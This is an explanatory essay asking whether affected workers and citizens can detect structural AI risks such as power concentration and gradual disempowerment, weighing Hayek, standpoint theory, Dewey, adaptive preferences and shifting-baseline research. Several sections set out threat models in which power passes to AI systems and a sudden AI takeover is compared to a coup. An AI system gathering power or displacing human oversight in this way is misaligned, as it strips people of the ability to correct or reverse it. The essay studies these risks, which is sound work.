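# Can workers, citizens and civil society identify structural AI risks such as power concentration and disempowerment?

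## Structural AI risks and the claim about who can spot them

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, not from one system's failure or one person's misuse. A whole occupation may lose its work, one or two companies may come to control a market that everyone depends on, or a government may no longer need its citizens' cooperation. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its makers intended. Some researchers think such changes could build on one another until humanity loses control of its future.

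Technical safety work mostly tests AI systems, and a test of one system reveals little about who is gaining or losing power around it. This limitation motivates the claim that workers, citizens and civil society organisations might spot structural risks better than technical experts, because they live with the changes. The claim is easy to accept too quickly, because noticing that something has gone wrong at work is very different from judging that many such problems could end in catastrophe.

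### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the category of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because they thought the usual way of sorting AI risks left too much out. Analysts at the time divided the risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically (such as faking a voice recording to commit fraud), and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). Both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and to a single agent whose behaviour needs fixing. In many situations, though, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

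Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The possible structural effects that Zwetsloot and Dafoe list for AI include monopoly, labour displacement, the erosion of privacy, and pressure on nuclear powers to strike first if AI makes their missiles easier to find.

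Existing structures also affect AI systems. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

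The crash was an accident with structural causes, so the category of structural risk has no clear boundary. *clarifications about structural risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise notes that one can reserve the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries will then be vague. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same complaint differently, which matters for any count of the structural risks the public has named.

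Power concentration occurs when a few people, companies or states gain control of economic, political or military power. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, describes how the AI market could lead to it. Leading models are expensive to train but cheap to run. The report gives figures of $40 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and a few cents to answer a query. The leading companies can therefore serve a huge market cheaply, and smaller firms often trade their innovations for access to the leaders' computers and models. Once critical sectors depend on one supplier, governments may feel unable to let it fail. This may lead the supplier to take more risks, although research on that effect is mixed.

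A related danger is institutional capture, which happens when a public body or process comes to serve the interests it is supposed to check. A regulator that must ask AI companies how their products work is clearly at risk of this.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Unlike power concentration, it can happen without any person or group gaining power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that debate has often centred on power collecting in a small group of people, and they add the possibility that much of it passes to AI systems at everyone's expense. To workers and citizens, the two could look the same for a long time. For example, a warehouse worker whose tasks a machine can do loses bargaining power because the employer has an alternative to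 their labour, but the worker can't tell from that loss alone whether power has passed to a few people or to AI systems.

### How people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well, and ask what keeps them doing so. They argue that it is partly because people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because institutions need people. About 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies cater to customers who have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

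States also depend on people to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to that need. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse orders. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections are hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without them.

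AI could remove the need that employers and states have for people's work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, but AI may compete with humans across nearly all mental work. If it does, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and unions would lose leverage because employers would have another source of labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. The nearest available precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and tends to be less accountable to its population.

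That precedent gives the argument limited support. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's independence from its taxpayers does not by itself end democracy. The argument depends even more on the forecast that AI will replace people in almost all kinds of work, which no historical case can test.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy state would rescue an ailing economy, or the reverse. None of them requires an AI system that seeks power. First, institutions can influence each other as effectively for bad ends as for good ones, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Second, a rescue can move the problem elsewhere. If automation ended most wages and the government paid everyone an income instead, the economic problem would become a political one, because citizens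 would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Third, the same incentives affect every institution at once. Companies that insist on human oversight lose ground to those that do not, and countries that hold back fear falling behind their rivals.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows strongly and elections continue, though politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to legislate and even what the law is. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have allowed more elaborate traditional art, wider sharing of cultural knowledge and closer ties between tribes, yet these peoples' cultures are now relatively marginal within modern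 states. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and supply chains for human necessities shrink because people have so little money to spend.

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as either human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's potential to thrive. Absolute disempowerment could cause extinction, since people without resources may be unable to keep themselves alive. A permanent collapse could happen without anyone dying. Kulveit and colleagues count the end state as existential because it would be global and because people would have lost the tools they might use to reverse it, including strikes, votes and, as a last resort, revolt. Whether the term should cover a comfortable but powerless humanity as well as an extinct one is partly a question of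 values. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could accept all the factual claims in the argument and still consider relative disempowerment much less bad than extinction.

### Collapse instead of drift, and the objection that people fight back

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) reached a related conclusion through a different argument. In the standard "decisive" picture, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions build up and interact, and society's ability to recover weakens until an event that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

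Her illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, and its figures are not forecasts. It combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic upheaval, and rights violations. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, years of disinformation prevent a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

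The two accounts differ in the signs people would need to look for. Kasirzadeh describes growing fragility, which appears as breaches, crashes and unrest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift in which institutions may run more smoothly than before, with lower crime and better public services, so people may have little to complain about.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any resistance. In his view, they treat technology as the main driver of events and include only feedback that makes matters worse. But workers have resisted new technology before: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America bargained and struck over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens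 are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. The European Union's labour protections might also absorb shocks that would cause turmoil in the United States. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before that AI exists.

The charge that the two earlier papers describe only reinforcing feedback is too strong, since both partly answer it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds to shape policy and opinion, and a state with AI-powered policing might predict and shut down unrest before it exerts any pressure. They also discuss regulation and taxes on AI revenue as counterweights, though mostly as stopgaps.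 Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and argues that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage accumulates.

The rest of the criticism is stronger. Neither paper establishes how much organised opposition it would take to stop the process, or under what conditions the opposition would win. This weakens any suggestion that the process is inevitable, but it could still happen. Jedlička himself accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out, and warns that societies' past escapes from technological traps may reflect survivorship bias.

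This dispute matters for participation because, in his account, public recognition of the problem is one of the things that could halt it. But a movement can grow without a correct diagnosis. He remarks that whom the public blames for a round of lay-offs matters more politically than the true cause, but identifying risks depends on finding that cause.

### What participation is supposed to find

Participatory identification means that affected people or their organisations, and not only technical experts, help find and name risks. Affected people are the workers, citizens and communities who live or work under the AI systems. Methods include card games that prompt discussion of possible harms, scenario workshops, and audits in which ordinary users probe a product. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) distinguishes identification, which uncovers potential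 harms, from assessment, which measures them to help set priorities. Specialists often do the assessment, such as the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls participatory approaches "especially helpful for identifying higher-priority risks to users". It gives the modest example of a chatbot that invents a polling station for someone who asks where to vote. Evaluators who know that people ask chatbots about elections will know to test for this. The report also recommends crowd audits, where everyday users search together for harms, and easy ways for the public to report problems. It discusses labour market effects separately, under long-term impact assessment, and warns that trends are difficult to trace to any single cause because so many other factors are at work. For that assessment, it also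 calls for "diverse perspectives" and analysis from several disciplines.

The newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), still lists participation, but more briefly. It says that domain experts, users and affected communities "provide insights into likely risks", and it presents its list of methods as suited to many types of risk, including systemic ones. Its systemic risks are labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy; market concentration no longer has its own section, as it did in 2025. The report also notes limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world. Both editions endorse participation in general terms, but neither edition's passage on it claims that affected people are better than experts at finding structural risks, let alone that they can recognise a slow catastrophe.

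### The claim at full strength

The best argument for the claim is that affected people are already where the evidence will appear. If AI shifts power through contracts, work schedules, pay and access to officials, the first signs will appear there, in thousands of different places, and no laboratory test before a product's release can study such diffuse effects. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) adds that affected people may not need technical or legal knowledge to realise that they are suffering harm or injustice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness and AI safety, adds that institutions' incentives often conflict with safety goals, so outsiders may raise problems that insiders would prefer to leave alone.

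This argument requires only that workers have a comparative advantage in finding structural problems, meaning that they give up less by doing it than experts would. They can have one even if experts are better analysts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month a safety researcher could find either eight flaws in a model or four structural problems in workplaces, while a union's research officer could find either one flaw or three structural problems. The researcher is better at both jobs, but gives up finding two flaws for each structural problem found, while the union officer gives up only a third of a flaw. It therefore makes sense for the researcher to test models and the union to look at workplaces. By this reasoning, participation would be useful for addressing structural risks even if it could do little about, say, AI-assisted biological weapons.

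The example works because it compares affected people with a safety engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the study of structural risk, and a labour economist with good payroll data can look for falling wages without giving up any model testing. Many of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP or the growing complexity of legislation, would also come from statisticians and researchers. For the claim to hold against these experts, affected people must know something that the data omit, or notice it before the data show it.

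Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector, pool their findings and try to detect when the combined risk approaches a dangerous threshold, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. Affected people could send reports to such a network, but being good at reporting is not evidence that they can judge when the threshold is near.

Five tests separate the different things that the claim combines. A group can pass one test and fail another, and on each test the useful comparison is with others who might do the same job.

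- Access: do affected people have evidence that others lack? A courier working under algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors, rates or disciplines workers) may know that offers dried up the week after she refused three jobs, a pattern that no public dataset records.
- Attribution: do they name the right cause? A translator whose rates have halved may blame AI when the main client has simply cut its budget.
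- Timing: do they see it earlier? Clerks in a benefits office might notice that nobody overrules the software any more, years before an auditor does.
- Accuracy: how often are they right? If a union issues twenty warnings and four prove correct, a regulator needs to know about the other sixteen.
- Scale: can they judge whether it adds up to a catastrophe? Nurses can report that they have lost their say over staffing at one hospital, but that report cannot show whether people everywhere are losing their say over the economy and the state.

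## Arguments about what affected people can and cannot know

Two groups can find more hazards between them if they divide the work by comparative advantage. In an invented example, a team of experts can find either 10 structural hazards or 20 technical ones in a month, while a group of workers can find either 6 structural hazards or 2 technical ones. The experts are better at both, but they give up two technical hazards for each structural one they find, while the workers give up only a third of one.

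If workers and experts each split the month evenly between structural and technical hazards, together they find 8 structural and 11 technical ones. If the workers instead look only for structural hazards, they find 6, and the experts can find another 2 in a fifth of their month and 16 technical hazards in the rest. The total rises from 19 to 24 without anyone working longer or becoming more skilled.

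The example shows how to divide the work, but it assumes that every finding is correct, so it can't show whether the workers' findings are reliable. Suppose half of the workers' six structural findings are wrong and everything else is right. The workers then give up two technical hazards to find three real structural ones, which is still far fewer per structural hazard than the experts give up. They would keep their comparative advantage until five of the six findings were wrong, so a group can have a comparative advantage and still be unreliable.

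Accuracy matters much more if experts have to check the reports. Suppose the experts could find one technical hazard in the time it takes to check one report. Checking six reports then means giving up six technical hazards, on top of the two that the workers gave up. If half the reports are wrong, finding three structural hazards means giving up eight technical ones, or about 2.7 each, and the experts would do better to look for structural hazards themselves. When checking takes this long, workers have to be right at least two-thirds of the time.

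In practice, workers rarely choose between the two kinds of search. A courier who documents how an app allocates jobs would otherwise be earning money or sleeping, not testing language models, so somebody may have to fund the work. Whether it is worth funding depends on what couriers can know, and people argued about that kind of question long before AI became a concern.

### Knowledge that does not fit into statistics

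In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against central planning. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought people undervalued knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has. Statistics cannot include it, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may matter for a decision.

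Hayek also noticed that economic totals are much steadier than the events beneath them. He attributed this to constant adjustment by people on the ground, such as one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. If he was right, official figures can stay steady because people are working hard to make up for problems. A hospital's waiting times might hold steady after it installs scheduling software only because nurses spend their breaks correcting the rota. The nurses would then know about the strain well before it showed in the figures. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect affected people to notice problems early.

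The rest of Hayek's argument gives less support to participation. He wanted people to use their local knowledge to make decisions themselves, rather than send it to a central board, and a public body that collects workers' warnings looks more like the board. He also thought that the "man on the spot" could not decide well from local facts alone and needed some information about the wider economy, which he could get from prices.

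In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. Most of them never learn whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal, and Hayek considered it a great strength of the price system that they don't need to. But anyone trying to identify a structural risk needs to know the cause. A translator whose rates have fallen can conclude that she should look for other work, but she can't tell from the rates why they fell. Citizens who lose influence over their government don't have even a price to go by.

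### What people with less power may see

In Hayek's account, nearly everyone has some advantage in knowledge over everyone else. Standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers developed from Marxist ideas in the 1970s, attributes a more specific advantage to people with little power. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, the philosopher Wylie (2003) calls its central idea the inversion thesis: people whom a social structure puts at a disadvantage may know some things better than the people it favours. One reason is that they often have to understand the powerful to get by, while the powerful have little need to understand them.

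Wylie's main illustration comes from a novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a Black domestic worker whose rich white employers are covering up a murder. They talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she learns from what they say, the messes she cleans and the rubbish she takes out. When she can't explain something, she asks Miz Minnie, who hears what domestic workers have seen in other houses. Blanche can therefore test her suspicions against evidence the family doesn't know she has.

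A detective story can show how such knowledge might arise but not how common it is. Wylie also gives a real case from archaeology, where research on gender grew quickly after the first generation in which women made up more than 20% of the field, and women did most of it. Nearly half the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, so their position seems to have changed the questions they asked even without shared politics. But these researchers were trained archaeologists with access to the evidence, and most people who work under an AI system have no comparable training or access.

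Wylie describes the advantage as "neither automatic nor all encompassing". Drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, she points out that oppressed people are often kept from education, and so from the tools for explaining how their oppression came about. Maquiladora workers know in detail how managers use work discipline to extract profit, but they may know little about the movements of capital that brought their factory from West Virginia or may next take it to Indonesia. Of the five tests, these workers pass the one for access and quite possibly fail the one for attribution.

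There is also a trade-off between depth and breadth. Wylie treats objectivity as a set of virtues that nobody can maximise all at once. A claim can fit a rich body of local evidence, or it can hold across many settings, and improving it in one respect often weakens it in the other. A warehouse picker's account of her shift has depth, but more detail about the warehouse will not provide the breadth needed to judge that people everywhere are losing influence over the economy.

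Standpoint theorists also distinguish a social location, which a person occupies, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about that location, usually with others. The distinction affects whom a regulator should ask. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen drivers collects the views of people who share a location. A drivers' association that has spent three years comparing its members' pay records may have achieved a standpoint, and its views could be better informed but less typical of drivers in general.

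Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. She argues that the best questions come from the lives of marginalised people, but that the answers may lie elsewhere, including in what policymakers believe and do. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Researchers who start from the lives of women who do most of the caring and cleaning will ask why this work falls to women and how that affects the economy and the state. Men absorbed in abstract work, which the caring and cleaning frees them to do, may not think to ask these questions.

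Harding also argues that greater rigour among experts may not be enough, because scientific methods are fairly good at catching an individual scientist's bias, but an assumption shared by the whole field can pass every check. If everyone studying AI risk wrongly assumed that the danger lay inside the models, testing the models more carefully might not reveal the mistake.

On this view, a benefits clerk might ask why nobody in the office can overrule the software any more, and lawyers, economists and company insiders would help to answer. Asking this question is part of identifying a risk, but it is a much smaller contribution than spotting structural risks better than experts do. A sociologist who spends six months in the office might also arrive at the question, since Harding says that anyone can start their thinking from marginalised lives.

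Harding calls such a starting point necessary, though not sufficient, for maximising objectivity. "Necessary" seems too strong if the task is only to notice that a risk exists, since Kulveit and colleagues reached the idea of gradual disempowerment largely through economic and political theory. Harding could reply that their account is still partial, and that people who have already lived without much influence would have asked different questions about it.

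### Democracy as a way of finding problems

The American philosopher John Dewey thought the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He wanted experts to investigate and the public to judge how the findings bear on common concerns. He also thought experts who form a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Dewey was arguing with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row and doubted that anyone had time to form a worthwhile opinion on every public question.

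Dewey's comparison works well for harms that people feel, such as a cut to a driver's pay by an app, but badly for relative disempowerment, because people who stay comfortable don't feel the loss. Lippmann's doubt is hard to dismiss in that case, since citizens would have to follow tax revenue, company ownership and the drafting of laws to find out that anything was wrong.

Dewey also saw that the people a problem affects are often scattered and may not realise that they share it. Shuffelton, writing in the journal *Education and Culture*, describes the Chicago teachers' strike of 2012 as a case where people briefly did realise this. Mayor Rahm Emanuel wanted a longer school day and year without a matching rise in pay, but much of the support from parents and teachers came from deeper concerns about politicians and their "expert" advisers. The dispute over hours and pay grew into one about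 who should run the schools, which is roughly the step from a local harm to a structural one. However, the strikers had a union to organise them, and finding a shared complaint is not evidence that they had diagnosed it correctly.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops Dewey's view into an account of democracy as a form of inquiry. Some defences of democracy rest on the mathematics of majority votes, or on evidence that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals. Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it also includes discussion and feedback. In this model, a government tries a policy, people it harms object through protests and elections, and the government revises the policy. One of her examples is community forestry in South Asia, where groups weakened their own ability to learn by suppressing women's participation.

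Anderson's account is a better defence of participation than the idea that ordinary people are wise, because it requires only that they report harms, that institutions respond, and that mistakes can be reversed. Tenants can complain about a policy that raises rents and vote at the next election, but the public may have no later chance to correct a policy that takes away its power to change policies. Her argument therefore supports listening to affected people early, but it offers very little help once they have lost their influence.

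### Why people might not object

The arguments so far assume that people who are losing something will want it back. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) gives a reason to doubt this. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to fit what they think they can have. He criticises the utilitarian idea that a fair arrangement is one that satisfies people's wants. By that measure the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them.

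LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's version, people unconsciously adjust their preferences to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen worried more broadly that people who have long lived with deprivation learn to expect little and so report more satisfaction than their circumstances warrant. A call-centre worker who once wanted a say over her shifts might sincerely tell an interviewer that she has never cared much about it.

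This objection is much stronger against some questions than others. Workers who have adapted to having little influence may say they are satisfied when asked "Are you satisfied with your influence at work?" But a contented worker can answer a factual question, such as "When did a manager last overrule the software, and what happened?", as well as an angry one. Adaptation can also distort factual answers, as when Elster's fox decides that ripe grapes are sour. Experiments can measure how far people stop noticing a slow change, as distinct from no longer minding it.

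Contentment can also be a considered preference rather than an adaptation to loss. Someone may think it over and decide that she would rather have shorter hours than more control, and an outsider who dismisses this as adaptation is refusing to listen. It is hard to tell adaptation from a considered preference in a single interview. It may help to interview the same people before and after the change, or to ask what they would choose if the lost option came back.

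The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can prevent grievances from forming by shaping what people want. John Gaventa used this idea to explain why people in a poor Appalachian valley had for long periods barely challenged the company that owned much of its land and minerals. If they were right, silence in a workplace is not evidence that all is well, and it may be least informative where an employer has the most power.

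No evidence could refute an argument that treats complaints as proof of a problem and silence as proof of a worse one. Lukes's answer was to look at what people do when the pressure on them eases. If complaints about scheduling software rise sharply in the year after a warehouse gains a union, the earlier silence probably reflected a lack of power, though the union may also have taught people what to complain about. If complaints don't rise, the workers may just not have minded the software. This test is workable only where the pressure eases, and under gradual disempowerment it might not.

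### Harms without a name

People may also feel a harm and object to it, yet lack the words to explain it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, where a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to make sense of an important part of their experience. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had no accepted term for her reason for leaving, and the authorities turned her down. Women who met to discuss her case found that others had similar experiences, which they decided to call "sexual harassment".

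The example supports both sides. Wood knew that something was wrong, but until the problem had a name she couldn't get an official to recognise it, and other women couldn't easily see that their cases were like hers. Affected people, not experts, came up with the name at a meeting. Once the problem had a name, people could count cases, write rules and bring lawsuits.

Wylie (2011), in *What Knowers Know Well*, considers a later change in how people understood gender inequality at universities, after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a report in 1999 on women in its School of Science. She argues that standpoint theory helps to explain the change, and gives particular attention to activists' research on workplaces. Her case suggests that people who organise can find a word for a problem and also produce research that provides evidence for what they privately suspected.

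Structural AI risks would be harder than sexual harassment to name by comparing memories. Victims of sexual harassment have witnessed the conduct that the term refers to, but "gradual disempowerment" refers to a cause, a worldwide trend and a forecast, which a group of workers could not fully confirm from their own memories. They might more easily name one part of it, such as being unable to find anyone with the authority to change an automated decision.

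Workers can also get a name for a problem from researchers. They may now use "gradual disempowerment", a concept researchers developed, to describe things they had already noticed, which could bring useful evidence to light. But learning the term together with its theory also encourages people to fit ordinary grievances to it, and an interviewer who explains the theory first will have trouble knowing what the workers would have reported without it.

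### One pathway and who could see it

How much these arguments matter depends on where evidence of the risk would appear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a simple pathway based on the work of Kulveit and colleagues. Capable general-purpose AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid jobs, and they lose their autonomy and eventually can't afford what they need to survive. Chin notes that intervening at the start of this pathway is difficult because people want capable AI for good reasons. Most of the work would have to come later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. The pathway is one scenario, and Chin assigns no probabilities to it.

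The table below divides that pathway into smaller links, using the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe. Where each link would become visible is a matter of judgement, and some would be visible in more than one place.

| Link | Where people could see it | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds AI that can do most of a job | Inside AI companies, until release | Internal test results and product plans |
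| An employer hands decisions to the AI | Inside the workplace | Staff who may no longer overrule it |
| Employers stop training people for work they expect to automate | Inside the workplace, then in aggregate data | No new trainees, then less entry-level hiring |
| Displaced workers find no comparable work | Aggregate data | Records that follow people's pay from job to job |
| Income moves from workers to the owners of AI | Aggregate data | A falling labour share of GDP |
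| Companies use that income to shape policy | Inside companies and governments | Private lobbying and contract terms |
| A government depends less on its citizens | Aggregate data for its revenue, inside government for its decisions | More tax from AI profits, and plans that give citizens less weight |
| People can no longer reverse the change | No single place | Strikes, votes and court rulings that alter nothing |

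In a hypothetical insurance office, 60 people handle claims. Management brings in an AI system that drafts decisions for staff to approve. Within a year, each handler has to process three times as many claims, overruling a draft requires a manager's signature, and the company has stopped hiring trainees. The staff can see all of this, and might even recognise the end of trainee hiring as an early sign of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over, which makes that outcome more likely.

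The handlers can't tell whether colleagues who left have found equally good jobs, except through a few friends. A statistician with tax records could find out. Neither the handlers nor the statistician would know that the AI supplier was planning to offer a version with no human approval, or that the insurance regulator had started using the same supplier's software to review complaints. Only a few people at the supplier and the regulator would know these things.

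Aggregate data can mislead too. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, GDP may grow quickly while more and more economic activity serves AI operations instead of human wants. Someone watching only GDP would think things were going well, and the claims handlers might have a better sense of the trend. A statistician would have to choose the right measure, such as labour's share of income, and reports from workplaces could help with that choice.

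Chin's historical comparison shows how a slow change that insiders can see may end in an event they can't explain. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell abruptly and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion. Automated trading had been spreading for years, and people in trading firms had almost certainly noticed. But it took an official investigation to trace the fall to one large sale of futures contracts and the algorithmic selling that followed.

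The steps toward disempowerment that workers see best are also weak evidence of it, because ordinary automation would produce them too. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that society is on the path to disempowerment and a 90% chance that it is going through a normal wave of automation. Widespread reports of lost jobs might be 95% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second. Such reports should raise the 10% only to about 10.5%. Suppose instead that tax records show displaced workers finding no comparable work for 20 years, and that this is 60% likely in the first case and 5% likely in the second. That evidence would raise the 10% to about 57%.

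The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how workers' early reports could be entirely accurate and still be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, while stronger evidence takes decades to collect. Early reports are useful mainly for deciding what to investigate. If claims handlers in 30 companies independently describe losing the power to overrule software, a regulator has good reason to demand the contracts and logs that the handlers can't obtain.

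The last link is unusual because people may discover it only by trying to exercise their power. If a union strikes and the company's output barely falls, the union learns something about its leverage that no survey would have revealed. But a single strike could fail for many reasons, including bad timing, so the union would still need to compare its experience with others'.

### Losing the people who would notice

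When AI replaces people, it removes those who would notice the power concentration and disempowerment that participation is supposed to detect, and better surveys can't fix this. An employer that replaces its claims handlers loses the staff who knew which decisions were unfair, and a government that replaces officials loses people who might have seen an unlawful instruction and leaked it. Replacing soldiers removes people who can notice what an order would do to a crowd and refuse to carry it out.

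The number of complaints can be badly misleading when automation reduces the number of people who could complain. Suppose an office has 100 staff, and 10 of them report a problem each year. The office then automates most of the work and keeps 10 staff, and conditions worsen so much that the share reporting a problem doubles to 20%. The annual total still falls from 10 reports to 2, so anyone watching only the total would think the office had improved by 80%. Dividing the total by the number of staff corrects this error, but there is no rate to calculate once all the staff are gone.

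The people who remain may not be typical either. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace decision-makers who resist handing work to AI. The same pressure within an organisation would tend to remove the people most likely to raise an alarm. Those who stay to supervise may have the authority to stop the system but be unable to follow what it is doing, since AI could work at a speed and scale that no human can oversee.

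Human discretion is not always a safeguard. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende even though his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier. Soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order can also turn on an elected government, so a state that no longer needed them might be safer from coups. But it would also lose one of the few limits on what its rulers could do, which makes this a poor trade unless something else can restrain them.

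One reply is that new sources of evidence replace the old witnesses. People whose insurance claims are refused still know it, whether a clerk or a machine made the decision. Former staff know what the office used to be like and no longer have to fear for their jobs. AI systems can also keep logs far more complete than anyone's memory. These sources help people notice problems, but claimants see only the result, former staff's knowledge goes out of date, and the logs belong to the company or government that outsiders want to check.

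The reply is much weaker when applied to refusal. A claims handler can decline to sign an unfair rejection, and if enough handlers do so, the company has to respond. A claimant can complain or sue, but can't stop the system from rejecting other claimants. Participation is therefore most valuable while affected people still have jobs that let them see the change and obstruct it, which is also when the evidence of catastrophe is weakest. A union might reasonably use that period to negotiate access to logs, record how decisions were made before automation, and secure a right to stop the system that remains even if its members are no longer needed to run it.

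## Experiments on noticing slow change

People usually judge whether something is normal by comparing it with what they are used to. If it changes slowly enough, what they are used to changes too, and they may never notice how much is different. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. It could undermine participation, because a worker judging how much say she has in her job might compare this year with last year rather than with the year before her employer introduced the software.

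Nobody can run gradual disempowerment as an experiment, so most of the evidence on whether people would notice it comes from studies of weather, coloured dots and politics. A few recent studies involve AI users directly, but they are more about personal skills than power.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted posts about weather in each county each week to measure how remarkable people found the temperature. Some counties and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so they could estimate how past exposure changed people's response to the same weather.

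People posted more about unusual temperatures at first, but the effect faded as those temperatures recurred. In cold conditions, temperatures 3°C below the 1981–1990 average no longer attracted extra comment once a county had experienced them for about five years in a row. Comment on unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. This suggests that people compare today's weather with the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four.

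To test whether people commented less on the weather because it no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, and the researchers found no sign that this effect shrank after five to ten years of exposure. The weather still worsened people's mood after they had stopped remarking on it, so this was not a case of adaptive preferences. If losing influence at work has a similar effect, asking staff whether anything unusual has happened would miss the loss. Regular measures of stress might detect it, but they wouldn't reveal the cause.

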